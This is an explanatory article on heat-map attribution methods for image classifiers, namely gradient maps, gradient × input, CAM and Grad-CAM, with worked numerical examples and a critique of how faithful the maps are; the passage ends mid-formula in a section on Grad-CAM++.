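# Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and the gradient-times-input product: what each measures and whether it shows what a network uses

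## Background: class scores, feature maps and gradients

Grad-CAM and integrated gradients are methods for explaining the output of an image classifier, a neural network that gives a picture a label such as "tiger cat". Both produce a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks some parts of the picture as important for the label. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first method, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the second. Each method multiplies a gradient, which measures how much a small change affects the output, by a value that the network received or computed. Grad-CAM takes the gradient at a layer deep inside the network, while integrated gradients takes it at the pixels.

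### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a colour picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes VGG, a network that passes a picture of 224 × 224 pixels through a stack of convolutional layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights that each cover a patch of 3 × 3 positions. The layer slides each filter across its input. At every position, it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces every negative result with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

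The resulting grid is the filter's feature map, and each number in it is an activation. A high activation means the filter's pattern is present around the corresponding place in the picture, an interpretation used in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015). In the last convolutional layers, the patterns can be as specific as parts of objects.

VGG's first convolutional layer has 64 filters and its last has 512. Five max-pooling layers shrink the feature maps by keeping only the largest number in each 2 × 2 block, so the side of the grid falls from 224 to 112, 56, 28, 14 and then 7. The smaller maps still contain information about position, but more coarsely. In a 14 × 14 feature map, neighbouring cells correspond to places 16 pixels apart in the image, although each cell depends on a much larger patch.

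Networks differ in how they turn the final feature maps into class scores. VGG feeds all 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 activations into three fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs (with a ReLU after each of the first two layers). The outputs of these layers no longer correspond to places in the picture, so Selvaraju and colleagues take their evidence from the last convolutional layer. ResNet, introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), averages each 7 × 7 feature map to a single number and computes the class scores from these averages with one fully connected layer.

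Either way the network finishes with one number per class, a thousand in all for the thousand categories of the ImageNet challenge. This number is the class score, or logit. A final function, the softmax, turns the scores S₁, S₂ and so on into probabilities that add up to one:

p₁ = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂) + … + exp(S₁₀₀₀))

Heat-map methods often explain a class's score rather than its probability, because the probability can rise without any new evidence for the class. For example, if two classes have scores of 3 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.88. If the second score drops to −1, the first class's probability rises to 0.98, though its score has not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave this reason for using scores when they generated pictures typical of a class. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues,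 2021), however, allows either quantity in its definitions, and Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution for an output between 0 and 1. Two maps of the same picture may therefore explain different outputs.

### The gradient of a class score

The derivative of the class score with respect to one pixel value is the ratio of the change in the score to the change in that value, as the change in the value approaches zero. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all the pixel values. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so the gradient has 150,528 entries.

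Backpropagation, the algorithm that also supplies the gradients for training, finds the derivatives of the score with respect to all the input entries in a single backward pass. Nudging each entry in turn and rerunning the network would take 150,528 runs. By the chain rule, the derivative along one route from a pixel to the score is the product of the derivatives of its steps, and the total derivative is the sum of these products over all routes. Each type of layer has its own rule for passing the signal backward, and Simonyan and colleagues write these rules out. At a convolution, the signal passes through the same weights with the filter flipped. At a ReLU, it passes unchanged if the ReLU's input was positive and stops otherwise. At a max-pooling layer, the whole signal goes to the position that held the largest number.

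A picture of four pixels in a row, with the values 1, 3, 2 and 5, is enough to follow the procedure by hand. Let the network have one filter, which subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour and gives 2, −1 and 3. The ReLU turns these into the feature map 2, 0, 3. A fully connected layer with the weights 1, 4 and 2 then produces the class score:

S = 1·2 + 4·0 + 2·3 = 8

The backward pass starts with the derivatives of the score with respect to the three activations, which are the weights 1, 4 and 2. The middle ReLU received a negative number, so its derivative is 0 and the 4 becomes 0, leaving 1, 0 and 2. Each of these values is added to the derivative for its right-hand pixel and subtracted from the derivative for its left-hand pixel, which gives a gradient of −1, 1, −2, 2. Brightening the fourth pixel from 5 to 5.1 raises the score by 0.2, as its derivative of 2 predicts.

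The prediction is accurate only for small changes. The third pixel has a derivative of −2, so raising it from 2 to 4 should lower the score by 4. Instead, the score falls from 8 to 6 and then climbs back to 8, because the middle ReLU switches on when the pixel reaches 3 and its large weight starts to affect the score. The gradient does not reflect units that are off for the current picture but would switch on for nearby ones.

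Simonyan and colleagues turned the gradient into an image. They began with a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. For each pixel, they kept the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels. The result is a gradient map, or a saliency map in the narrow sense of the term.

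They took the map to show which pixels need to change least to affect the score most, and expected those pixels to lie on the object, which was partly right. They used the maps as the starting point for a program that cuts objects out of their background, and entered the result in the 2013 ImageNet object-localization contest. Their network had trained on class labels without object locations, and its error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had used them. The maps are also noisy, as Nielsen and colleagues note, with marks on parts of the picture that seem irrelevant. Since the absolute value discards the sign, the map doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

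### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient map free of noise would still leave open how much each pixel added to the score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two matters with an example about money. Someone puts x₁ dollars into one investment and x₂ dollars into another, and the capital after ten years is

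C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The next dollar should go into the second investment, because the derivative of C is 10 there and 1.05 for the first. This is true whatever sums are already invested. Now let x₁ be 100,000 dollars and x₂ be 1,000 dollars, so that the total capital C is 115,000 dollars. The first investment supplied 105,000 dollars of this, about 91%, and the second supplied 10,000 dollars, so the first ranks higher by contribution even though the second has the larger derivative. (The paper prints 1,000 for the second contribution, which is an error because it doesn't match the paper's own total.)

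The derivative measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly. The dollar amounts measure contribution, which is the share of the present output due to each feature. In this linear example, each contribution is exactly the derivative times the sum invested. For a picture, the same product is called gradient × input, and the more elaborate methods derive from it.

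Researchers use these words loosely. Nielsen and colleagues list attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as terms that writers use as synonyms. The meanings of "local" and "global" also vary. Ancona and colleagues use "local" for sensitivity and "global" for contribution, while Nielsen and colleagues use "local" for explanations of a single prediction and "global" for explanations of the whole model.

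An attribution is a number that a method assigns to an input feature, such as a pixel, to express how much that feature mattered to one output. Sundararajan and colleagues give a stricter definition. For a network F, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a second input x′, the baseline, an attribution is a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x), relative to x′. A heat map displays this list as colours in the shape of the picture, often with red for features that raise the output and blue for those that lower it.

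Assigning credit to a cause means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, and the baseline represents that absence. For the investor, the baseline was an empty account. For a picture, Sundararajan and colleagues propose a black image, arguing that the network's prediction for it is neutral. A different baseline can change which input gets the most credit. If the investor sets the baseline for the first investment at 95,000 dollars, that investment contributes only 1.05 × 5,000 = 5,250 dollars, less than the second investment's unchanged 10,000.

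There is also no known correct attribution to check a method's result against. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a method must find one number per feature but has only one prediction to fit them to, so infinitely many sets of numbers would fit. Researchers have therefore had to argue for their methods indirectly, from properties that a good attribution should have or from experiments on the network.

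### What people want heat maps for

The demand is still strong, largely because a classifier can be right for bad reasons. It may rely on a shortcut, a feature that appears with a label in the training pictures but is not part of what the label means. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes one classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner and another that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. It also says that shortcuts are common in medical tasks, where safety is at stake.

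Heat maps can reveal a shortcut that has little effect on a classifier's accuracy. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports an experiment on classifiers that tell horses from zebras, with a watermark on a varying share of the training pictures. When the share was 25%, the watermark changed accuracy by only 3.6%, but its average attribution rank was already about 2.3 among twelve image segments. At the highest share, the rank was 1.5, and the classifier called every watermarked picture a zebra and every other picture a horse. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method related to gradient × input.

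Heat maps also take little compute, requiring only access to the network's weights and a few backward passes. For this reason, *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) recommends them for quick inspection and debugging, but warns that an attractive map can fail to reflect the model.

In medicine, a map is meant to show a doctor which part of a scan led to a recommendation, so that the doctor can allow for the network's weaknesses. Grad-CAM is the most widely used method there. Of the 32 studies of three-dimensional scans in the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, 21 used Grad-CAM or a close relative, and four used integrated gradients or plain gradient maps. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found 47 studies that explained their classifiers, 31 of them with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's popularity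 is weak evidence that it works well, and *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* attributes it partly to the maps being easy to visualise. The same review cautions that the maps may mark regions that correlate with a diagnosis but are not valid evidence of disease.

A red patch over a tumour doesn't establish that the classifier relies on the tumour or that the heat map marks the pixels the classifier uses, though a radiologist who sees the patch will be inclined to trust the classifier. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of heat maps for mammograms, tests these two claims separately. Some lesions stand out from the tissue around them, so a map that merely picked out conspicuous spots would mark those lesions even if the classifier were relying on something elsewhere in the breast.

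## Multiplying the gradient by the input

The simplest way to get from sensitivity to contribution is to multiply each derivative by the value of its own pixel. For a class score S and an input x₁, …, xₙ, gradient × input gives pixel i the attribution

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) mainly compared their own method, DeepLIFT, with this product, but they reported that the product improved substantially on plain gradient maps. Computing the product takes one backward pass and one multiplication per colour value. They added the products for the three colour channels to get one number per pixel, and displayed only the positive numbers. They also proved that layer-wise relevance propagation reduces to the same product in ReLU networks if its rules take the biases into account.

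### Exact for a linear model, an estimate otherwise

In a linear model, S = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the derivative for pixel i is the weight wᵢ, so gradient × input is wᵢxᵢ. Setting the pixel to zero lowers the score by exactly wᵢxᵢ, whatever the values of the other pixels. Setting several pixels to zero together lowers it by the sum of their products. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient × input predicts the drop for groups of every size only if the network behaves like a linear model on the task.

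For other networks the product is an estimate. A first-order Taylor expansion follows the tangent line from the present input to the point where the pixel is zero:

S(x with xᵢ = 0) ≈ S(x) − xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Moving the terms around gives the product as an estimate of the drop in the score:

S(x) − S(x with xᵢ = 0) ≈ xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

For a smooth function, the estimate leaves out the curvature term, −½xᵢ² · ∂²S/∂xᵢ², and all higher terms. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so the estimate's errors come from the kinks between them, where a unit switches on or off. Ancona and colleagues write the exact drop as the pixel's value times the average derivative as the pixel goes from zero to its present value. Gradient × input uses only the derivative at the present value.

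The four-pixel network from the background section has enough kinks to cause trouble. Its class score was 8.

| Pixel | Value | Derivative | Gradient × input | Actual drop when the pixel goes to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 3 | −6 |
| Third | 2 | −2 | −4 | −4 |
| Fourth | 5 | 2 | 10 | 6 |

The estimate is right for the first and third pixels, because no unit switches on or off as they go to zero. It is too large for the fourth pixel, because one ReLU switches off when the pixel falls to 2, and the score then stays at 2. The estimate for the second pixel has the wrong sign. The product implies that the score would fall by 3 without this pixel, but setting it to zero raises the score from 8 to 14, because darkening it switches on the middle ReLU, which has a large weight of 4.

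The estimate also treats pixels one at a time. The four actual drops add up to −5, but setting all four pixels to zero together lowers the score by 8, because the effect of removing one pixel depends on which others remain.

How much this matters depends on the network. Ancona and colleagues found that, for one small fully connected network trained on MNIST handwritten digits, gradient × input matched the effect of removing single pixels more closely than the other gradient-based methods did. On Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, all the gradient-based methods they tried were poor at predicting even the sign of the effect.

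### Flat scores, black pixels and shifted inputs

A score saturates when further evidence no longer raises it. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a network of two inputs, which amounts to

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

The output is 0 when both inputs are 0, and 1 when either or both are 1. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 both derivatives are 0, so gradient × input assigns 0 to each input, although together they account for the whole output. Removing one input at a time would not reveal their role either, because the other keeps the output at 1. Integrated gradients handles this case by averaging the derivative along the whole path from the baseline to the input.

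An experiment in the 2016 paper may show the same problem. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain both the patterns GATA and CAGATG. At each position the input had a 1 for the letter present and a 0 for the other three, so gradient × input was the derivative for the letter present. In the sequence they display, gradient × input missed GATA, while DeepLIFT found both patterns. The comparison favours DeepLIFT, the method they were proposing, and doesn't show that saturation caused the miss.

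Another problem is that a pixel with the value 0 gets an attribution of 0 whatever its derivative. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a method of averaging gradient maps over noisy copies of a picture, gives the example of a black ball on a white background. If 0 stands for black, the map will never highlight the ball, even if the classifier recognises it correctly.

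Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ in the background and x₂ on the ball, and the score for "black ball" is S = 2x₁ − x₂. With a white background (1) and a black ball (0), the score is 2, and the attributions are 2 for the background and 0 for the ball. Yet the ball's colour matters, because brightening it to 0.5 lowers the score to 1.5. If the ball is very dark grey (0.1), its attribution is −0.1, which a heat map would colour as evidence against the class.

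This small model is linear, so both attributions show exactly what would happen if a pixel were set to zero. The problem is that a black pixel is already zero, so setting it to zero removes nothing. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) observe that gradient × input implicitly uses an all-zero input as its reference. Sarpong and Commey's survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), makes the more general point that every method that divides a prediction among features needs a reference, whether or not its users state one.

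What zero stands for depends in turn on how the programmer encodes the picture. Pixel values may run from 0 for black to 1 for white, but they may equally run from −1 to 0. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, show that a network can compensate for such a shift completely. Suppose that a unit in the first layer has the weights w and the bias b₁, and that every input moves by the same list of amounts m. The unit then needs a new bias:

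b₂ = b₁ − w·m

Its result is the same as before, because w·(x + m) + b₂ = w·x + b₁. Everything downstream is therefore the same, including the class scores and the gradient. Only the input has changed in gradient × input.

For the black ball, m is −1 for both pixels, so w·m = 2·(−1) − 1·(−1) = −1 and the new bias is 1. The background now has the value 0 and the ball has the value −1, and the score is still 2·0 − (−1) + 1 = 2. However, the background's attribution has fallen from 2 to 0, and the ball's has risen from 0 to 1. The bias contributes the remaining 1 to the score.

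Kindermans and colleagues ran the same comparison on MNIST digits, using a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs and a copy adjusted to take inputs from −1 to 0. Both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. They had identical gradient maps but different gradient × input maps. The black background could receive no attribution in the first network, and neither could any fully white part of a stroke in the second.

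The shift can also differ from pixel to pixel, so someone can choose it to make a picture appear in the map. For a digit x with gradient g and a desired map s, they solve (xᵢ + mᵢ) · gᵢ = sᵢ for the shift mᵢ at each pixel where gᵢ is not zero. Kindermans and colleagues made a checkerboard appear in the map of a digit this way, and designed another shift around a hand-drawn cat.

Adding a constant to all inputs is a routine step in preparing data. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that a method is unreliable if a step with no effect on the predictions changes its maps. One could reply that this step moves the reference from black to white, and that a contribution relative to white should differ from one relative to black. Even then, readers need to know how the inputs were encoded to interpret a gradient × input map.

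### What biases do to the sum

In the four-pixel network, the products −1, 3, −4 and 10 add up to the class score of 8, even though two of them are bad estimates. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that the products add up to the score in every ReLU network without biases.

The proof uses the fact that doubling every input doubles the number arriving at every ReLU, so the same units stay on and the score doubles. In general, S(kx) = k·S(x) for any positive k, so scaling the input up by a small fraction ε adds ε·S(x) to the score. Calculated from the gradient, this increase is ε times the sum of all the products xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ, so the sum must equal S(x). For networks that scale in this way, *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) shows that gradient × input also equals integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros,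 which can therefore be computed with a single backward pass.

Most networks have biases, so the argument does not hold for them. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a single ReLU with a bias of −10, whose output is max(0, x − 10). At x = 9.9, the output and the product are both 0. At x = 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but the product jumps to 10.1.

The missing −10 belongs to the bias. Srinivas and Fleuret treat each bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. This makes a network with biases into one without, and the theorem then gives

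S = (sum of xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ over all inputs) + (sum of bⱼ · ∂S/∂bⱼ over all biases)

In the example, 10.1 − 10 = 0.1, as expected. The second sum must include every bias in every layer, as well as quantities that act like biases, such as the running averages in batch normalisation, a common type of layer that standardises activations. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these hidden biases are often much larger than the explicit ones, so in a practical network the pixels' products may sum to a value far from the score.

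Their method FullGrad shows the bias terms as an image. A convolutional filter adds the same bias at every position, but the derivative of the score varies with position, so their product forms a grid like a feature map. FullGrad takes the absolute values of the gradient × input map and of all these grids, rescales each to run from 0 to 1, enlarges the grids to the size of the input image and adds them all. After the absolute values and the rescaling, the terms no longer add up exactly to the score. Srinivas and Fleuret call the map approximate because it merges the many terms of the full decomposition into one image. In their test on VGG-16, blacking out the pixels that FullGrad ranked lowest changed the output less than blacking out those that Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients ranked lowest.

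Including the biases makes the attributions sum to the output, but it doesn't solve the saturation problem. For the output 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, the decomposition assigns the whole output of 1 to the bias outside the max and nothing to x. Srinivas and Fleuret accept this result because the alternative is an attribution that depends on the choice of baseline. But a user still can't tell from the decomposition whether x mattered.

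They also prove that a map with one number per pixel can't both depend only on the weights and bias of the network's current linear region and contain enough information to recover the score from the map and the picture. Within such a region, where the same ReLUs are on, a network with n inputs is a linear function with n weights and one bias. That makes n + 1 numbers, and the map has room for only n. A gradient map meets the first condition but not the second. Gradient × input meets neither once there are biases, because it varies with the picture inside a region and is the same for two networks that differ only in their final bias.

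### The outline of the picture

The product is appealing partly because it looks better than a gradient map. Smilkov and colleagues agree that multiplying makes maps simpler and sharper, but doubt how much of the sharpness comes from the network. A border between black and white in the picture can produce a border in the product even where the gradient map has none.

A row of four pixels with the values 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8 can be multiplied by random numbers instead of a gradient. The random numbers 0.5, −0.9, −0.3 and 0.7 give 0, 0, −0.27 and 0.56. A second random draw of −0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and −0.4 gives 0, 0, 0.54 and −0.32. If the signs are ignored, both results are dark on the left and bright on the right, like the original row.

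In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) kept an ImageNet photograph x fixed, drew two random vectors u and v, and compared x × u with x × v. They measured similarity by the rank order of the pixels with signs, the rank order without signs, local structure, and the directions of edges. The photograph dominated the product even when the random vectors changed drastically. Two random maps with no photograph in them had an average similarity below 0.08 on all four measures, so the measures themselves did not produce this result. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that methods that multiply the gradient by the input could conceivably return little more than the input when the gradient looks noisy, as it tends to.

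The experiment shows that a map can resemble the object in the picture without containing any information about the network. Real gradient × input maps may still contain such information, because a real gradient is not random.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) measured the effect on MNIST digits in *A Note about*, a reply to the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). They multiplied each digit by two random vectors, dropped the signs, and ranked the pixels in each product by size. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.424, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This figure leaves out the black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical digit and are 0 after multiplication by any vector. Including them would inflate the correlation, because two random lists of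 positive numbers already correlate above 0.8 if the same half of their entries is set to zero.

When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs of integrated gradients, the correlation between those from a trained network and those from a randomised one fell to 0. For gradient × input, pixel values between 0 and 1 can't turn a positive derivative into a negative one, so the sign of each product comes from the network alone, while its size depends partly on the picture. Displaying absolute values therefore discards the part of the map that comes only from the network. Keeping the signs is only a partial remedy, because they poorly predicted how removing pixels would affect Inception v3. Sundararajan and Taly also concede that people look at the displayed map, not the numbers behind it.

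### Whether to multiply at all

Researchers disagree about whether the multiplication belongs in an explanation. Smilkov and colleagues left the question open and showed their maps both with and without it. They were concerned that the added sharpness may come from the image itself, and that a black ball whose pixels are encoded as zero would never be highlighted. But they granted that in a linear system wᵢxᵢ is a sensible measure of what a feature contributes. Kindermans and colleagues object that the product restricts attribution to non-zero inputs without justification.

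Ancona and colleagues reply that the real reason to multiply is to measure contribution, not to make the result sharper. The gradient alone measures sensitivity, which matters to someone who wants to change the output, for example by designing an adversarial perturbation, a tiny alteration to a picture that makes a classifier fail. They think an explanation should usually be about contribution. Shrikumar and colleagues agree, because a gradient alone describes the network at one point and not over a range of inputs.

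The reply makes a convincing case for multiplying the gradient by something, but a weaker one for multiplying it by the input. In the investment example, the capital was a linear function of the two sums, and a sum of zero meant that nothing had been invested. A picture classifier is not linear in its pixels, and a value of zero means that a pixel is black, not that it is absent. This is why the second pixel above received 3 points when removing it would have raised the score by 6, and why the black ball received none. The argument supports multiplying the pixel's difference from a deliberately chosen reference by a derivative that represents the whole distance between them. Gradient × input uses zero as the reference and takes the derivative only at the pixel's actual value.

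The reply also doesn't remove the doubt about sharpness. Even the exact contributions in a linear model are products of weights and pixel values, so both correct and meaningless maps can show the picture's outline, and its presence doesn't help tell them apart.

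## How class activation maps and Grad-CAM are built

Class activation maps (CAM) and Grad-CAM use activations in place of pixel values, normally those of the last convolutional layer, and give each feature map a weight that depends on the class. Gradient × input treats a black pixel as an absent one, which is often wrong. Zero has a clearer meaning after a ReLU, where it means that the filter's pattern is missing at that place or too faint to register.

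### Reading a map off the class score

Zhou and colleagues designed CAM for networks that end as ResNet does, with global average pooling and one fully connected layer that has a separate set of weights for each class. Let Aₖ(p) be the activation of feature map k at location p, Z the number of locations, and wₖ the weight of map k for the class. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it had little effect on accuracy, so the class score is

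S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) · Σₚ Aₖ(p)

where Σₖ adds over the feature maps and Σₚ over the locations. Exchanging the two sums gives

S = (1/Z) · Σₚ ( Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(p) )

The part in the outer parentheses has one value per location, and these values are the class activation map:

M(p) = Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(p)

The class score is the average of this map, so on a grid of four locations, a location with the value 16 adds 4 to the score. This contribution is exact because everything after the last convolutional layer is linear. For one photograph of a dome, the map for "dome" marked the round upper part of the building, and the map for "palace" marked the flat lower part.

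Zhou and colleagues preferred average pooling to max pooling because it encourages a network to respond to every distinctive part of an object. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation, so a strong response to one part is enough to produce a high value.

CAM requires this architecture, which limits its use. VGG has three fully connected layers, so no single weight connects a map to a class. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a new convolutional layer, average pooling and one fully connected layer, then trained the network further on 1.3 million pictures. The share of pictures whose top label was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. For AlexNet, an older classifier, it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two more convolutional layers only brought it down to 44.9%. A map from the rebuilt network explains that network, which may not work in the same way as the original.

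### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju and colleagues replaced the output weights with gradients, which exist for any differentiable network, so nobody has to rebuild or retrain it.

The user first chooses a class and takes its score before the softmax. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, report that some Grad-CAM code uses the probability instead, which can change the map. The derivative of the probability p₁ with respect to an activation A is

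∂p₁/∂A = p₁ · (∂S₁/∂A − p₁ · ∂S₁/∂A − p₂ · ∂S₂/∂A − …)

The subtracted terms are the gradients of all the class scores, each weighted by that class's probability. A map made this way shows which features favour the class over the other classes, including features that only lower another class's score.

The user also chooses a layer. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between capturing complex patterns and keeping information about position. In VGG, their maps for "tiger cat" became steadily worse at earlier layers. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps changed little between adjacent layers unless the grid changed size, and maps from the earlier, finer grids didn't highlight the animal. Filters in early layers respond to local features that a cat and a dog may share, so a single weight per feature map can't separate the two animals.

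Backpropagation then runs from the class score down to the chosen layer and no further. It gives one derivative for every activation, and Grad-CAM averages these over each feature map to get the map's weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σₚ ∂S/∂Aₖ(p)

If every activation in map k rose by the same tiny amount ε, the score would rise by Z · αₖ · ε. The weight therefore measures how sensitive the score is to the feature map as a whole. (HiResCAM, a later variant, skips the averaging and multiplies gradient and activation location by location.)

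Next, Grad-CAM adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

L(p) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(p) )

Selvaraju and colleagues added this ReLU to show only evidence for the class, since they thought negative locations probably belonged to other objects in the image. Without it, the maps sometimes marked more than the chosen class and located objects less accurately. Because the ReLU comes after the sum, evidence for and against the class at the same location cancels first. A location with strong evidence both ways can therefore end up at zero, the same as a location with no evidence.

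The weight αₖ measures how sensitive the score is to feature map k, while αₖ · Aₖ(p) estimates how much that feature map contributes to the score at location p. If a feature map has a positive weight but an activation of 0 at some location, it adds nothing to the heat map there, even though raising the activation may well increase the score. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the positive locations as those whose intensity should increase to raise the score, which fits the weights better than the map.

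Finally, the program rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges it to the size of the picture by bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring cells. The rescaling makes the strongest location bright red however weak the evidence is, so readers can compare colours within one heat map but not between the maps for two classes.

### Why Grad-CAM equals CAM where both apply

In a network built for CAM, the activation Aₖ(p) affects the class score only through the average of its feature map. Raising it by 1 raises that average by 1/Z and the score by wₖ/Z, so

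∂S/∂Aₖ(p) = wₖ/Z

The derivative is the same at every location, and so its average is also wₖ/Z. Substituting αₖ = wₖ/Z into the formula for Grad-CAM gives

L(p) = ReLU( M(p) ) / Z

Grad-CAM is therefore the positive part of CAM divided by a constant, and rescaling the map removes that constant. Selvaraju and colleagues omit the constant in their main text, giving αₖ = wₖ, but include it in their appendix. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum instead of an average, which makes αₖ and wₖ exactly equal.

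For example, suppose a network has two 2 × 2 feature maps, the first from a filter that responds to cats and the second from one that responds to dogs. If the weights for the class "cat" are 4 and −2 and the maps average 1.5 and 2, the cat score is 4 · 1.5 − 2 · 2 = 2. Each map has four values, so the derivative of the score is 4/4 = 1 with respect to each value in the first map and −2/4 = −0.5 with respect to each value in the second.

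| Location | First feature map | Second feature map | CAM | Grad-CAM before the ReLU | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | −8 | −2 | 0 |

The CAM values average 2, which is the cat score, and the Grad-CAM values add up to 2 before the ReLU. After the ReLU, the Grad-CAM values add up to 5, so the finished map no longer sums to the score.

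The proof requires average pooling and a single linear layer between the chosen feature maps and the score. In VGG, the derivative varies by location, so the average only summarizes it.

### Evidence against the class, and finer detail

Selvaraju and colleagues also propose a "counterfactual" map, which marks regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class. They reverse the sign of every gradient and leave the other steps unchanged. In the example, the weights become −1 and 0.5, and the map has 0 and 1 in the top row and 0 and 2 in the bottom row, so it marks the right-hand side, where the dog is. Setting both feature maps to zero there raises the cat score from 2 to 5, as expected.

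The counterfactual map is the part that the ordinary ReLU discards. The prediction is exact here because the example is linear after the feature maps. In VGG, it is an estimate from the gradient at the current picture, and making the map does not involve removing anything.

Grad-CAM maps are coarse, so they can locate a cat but can't show which details make it a tiger cat. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by combining the map with guided backpropagation, an older method that produces sharp pictures at the resolution of the input. Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass so that a signal gets through a ReLU only if both the signal and the ReLU's input are positive. Its pictures are nearly the same whichever class the user asks about. Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the Grad-CAM map and multiply it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation picture. For "tiger cat", the product shows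 the cat's stripes, pointed ears and eyes, but not the dog beside it.

Almost everything specific to the class in the product comes from the coarse map. The fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, which would produce much the same picture for "boxer". Sharp stripes in the product therefore don't establish that the network used the stripes to recognise a tiger cat. They may appear only because guided backpropagation picks out stripes and the coarse map was bright there.

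### Captions and questions about pictures

Grad-CAM can explain any differentiable output. For an image-captioning model, Selvaraju and colleagues took the gradient of the caption's log probability at the last convolutional layer of the VGG network that processes the image. When a caption mentioned a man and a pizza, the map highlighted both but not a nearby woman, whom the caption left out.

In visual question answering, a program scores about a thousand possible answers to a question about a picture and chooses among them. Selvaraju and colleagues asked one such program for the colour of a fire hydrant. The map for "red" marked the red lower part, the map for "yellow" marked the yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. This program's convolutional network processes only the picture, so all three maps combine the same feature maps and differ only in the weights.

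A map can also suggest that a program reached a correct answer without using the relevant object. A program built on AlexNet correctly answered "tennis ball" when asked what a person was hitting, but its map did not mark the ball. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that it had answered from context. Across 1,374 pairs of questions and pictures, Grad-CAM maps had a weak but above-chance rank correlation of 0.136 with maps of where people looked to answer. This correlation doesn't show whether the maps are faithful, because the program may use different regions from those people use.

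### Other ways of weighting the feature maps

Most later variants keep the weighted sum and change the weights. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018), in *Grad-CAM++*, wanted to stop small or repeated objects from fading. They imagine three feature maps of 80 cells, with 15, 4 and 2 active cells and a derivative of 1 at each active cell. Grad-CAM gives them weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the pattern with the smallest footprint almost vanishes. Grad-CAM++ drops negative gradients and replaces the plain average with a weighted sum. In the form that most code uses, the coefficient for a positive gradient g is

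1 / (2 + g · Σₚ Aₖ(p))

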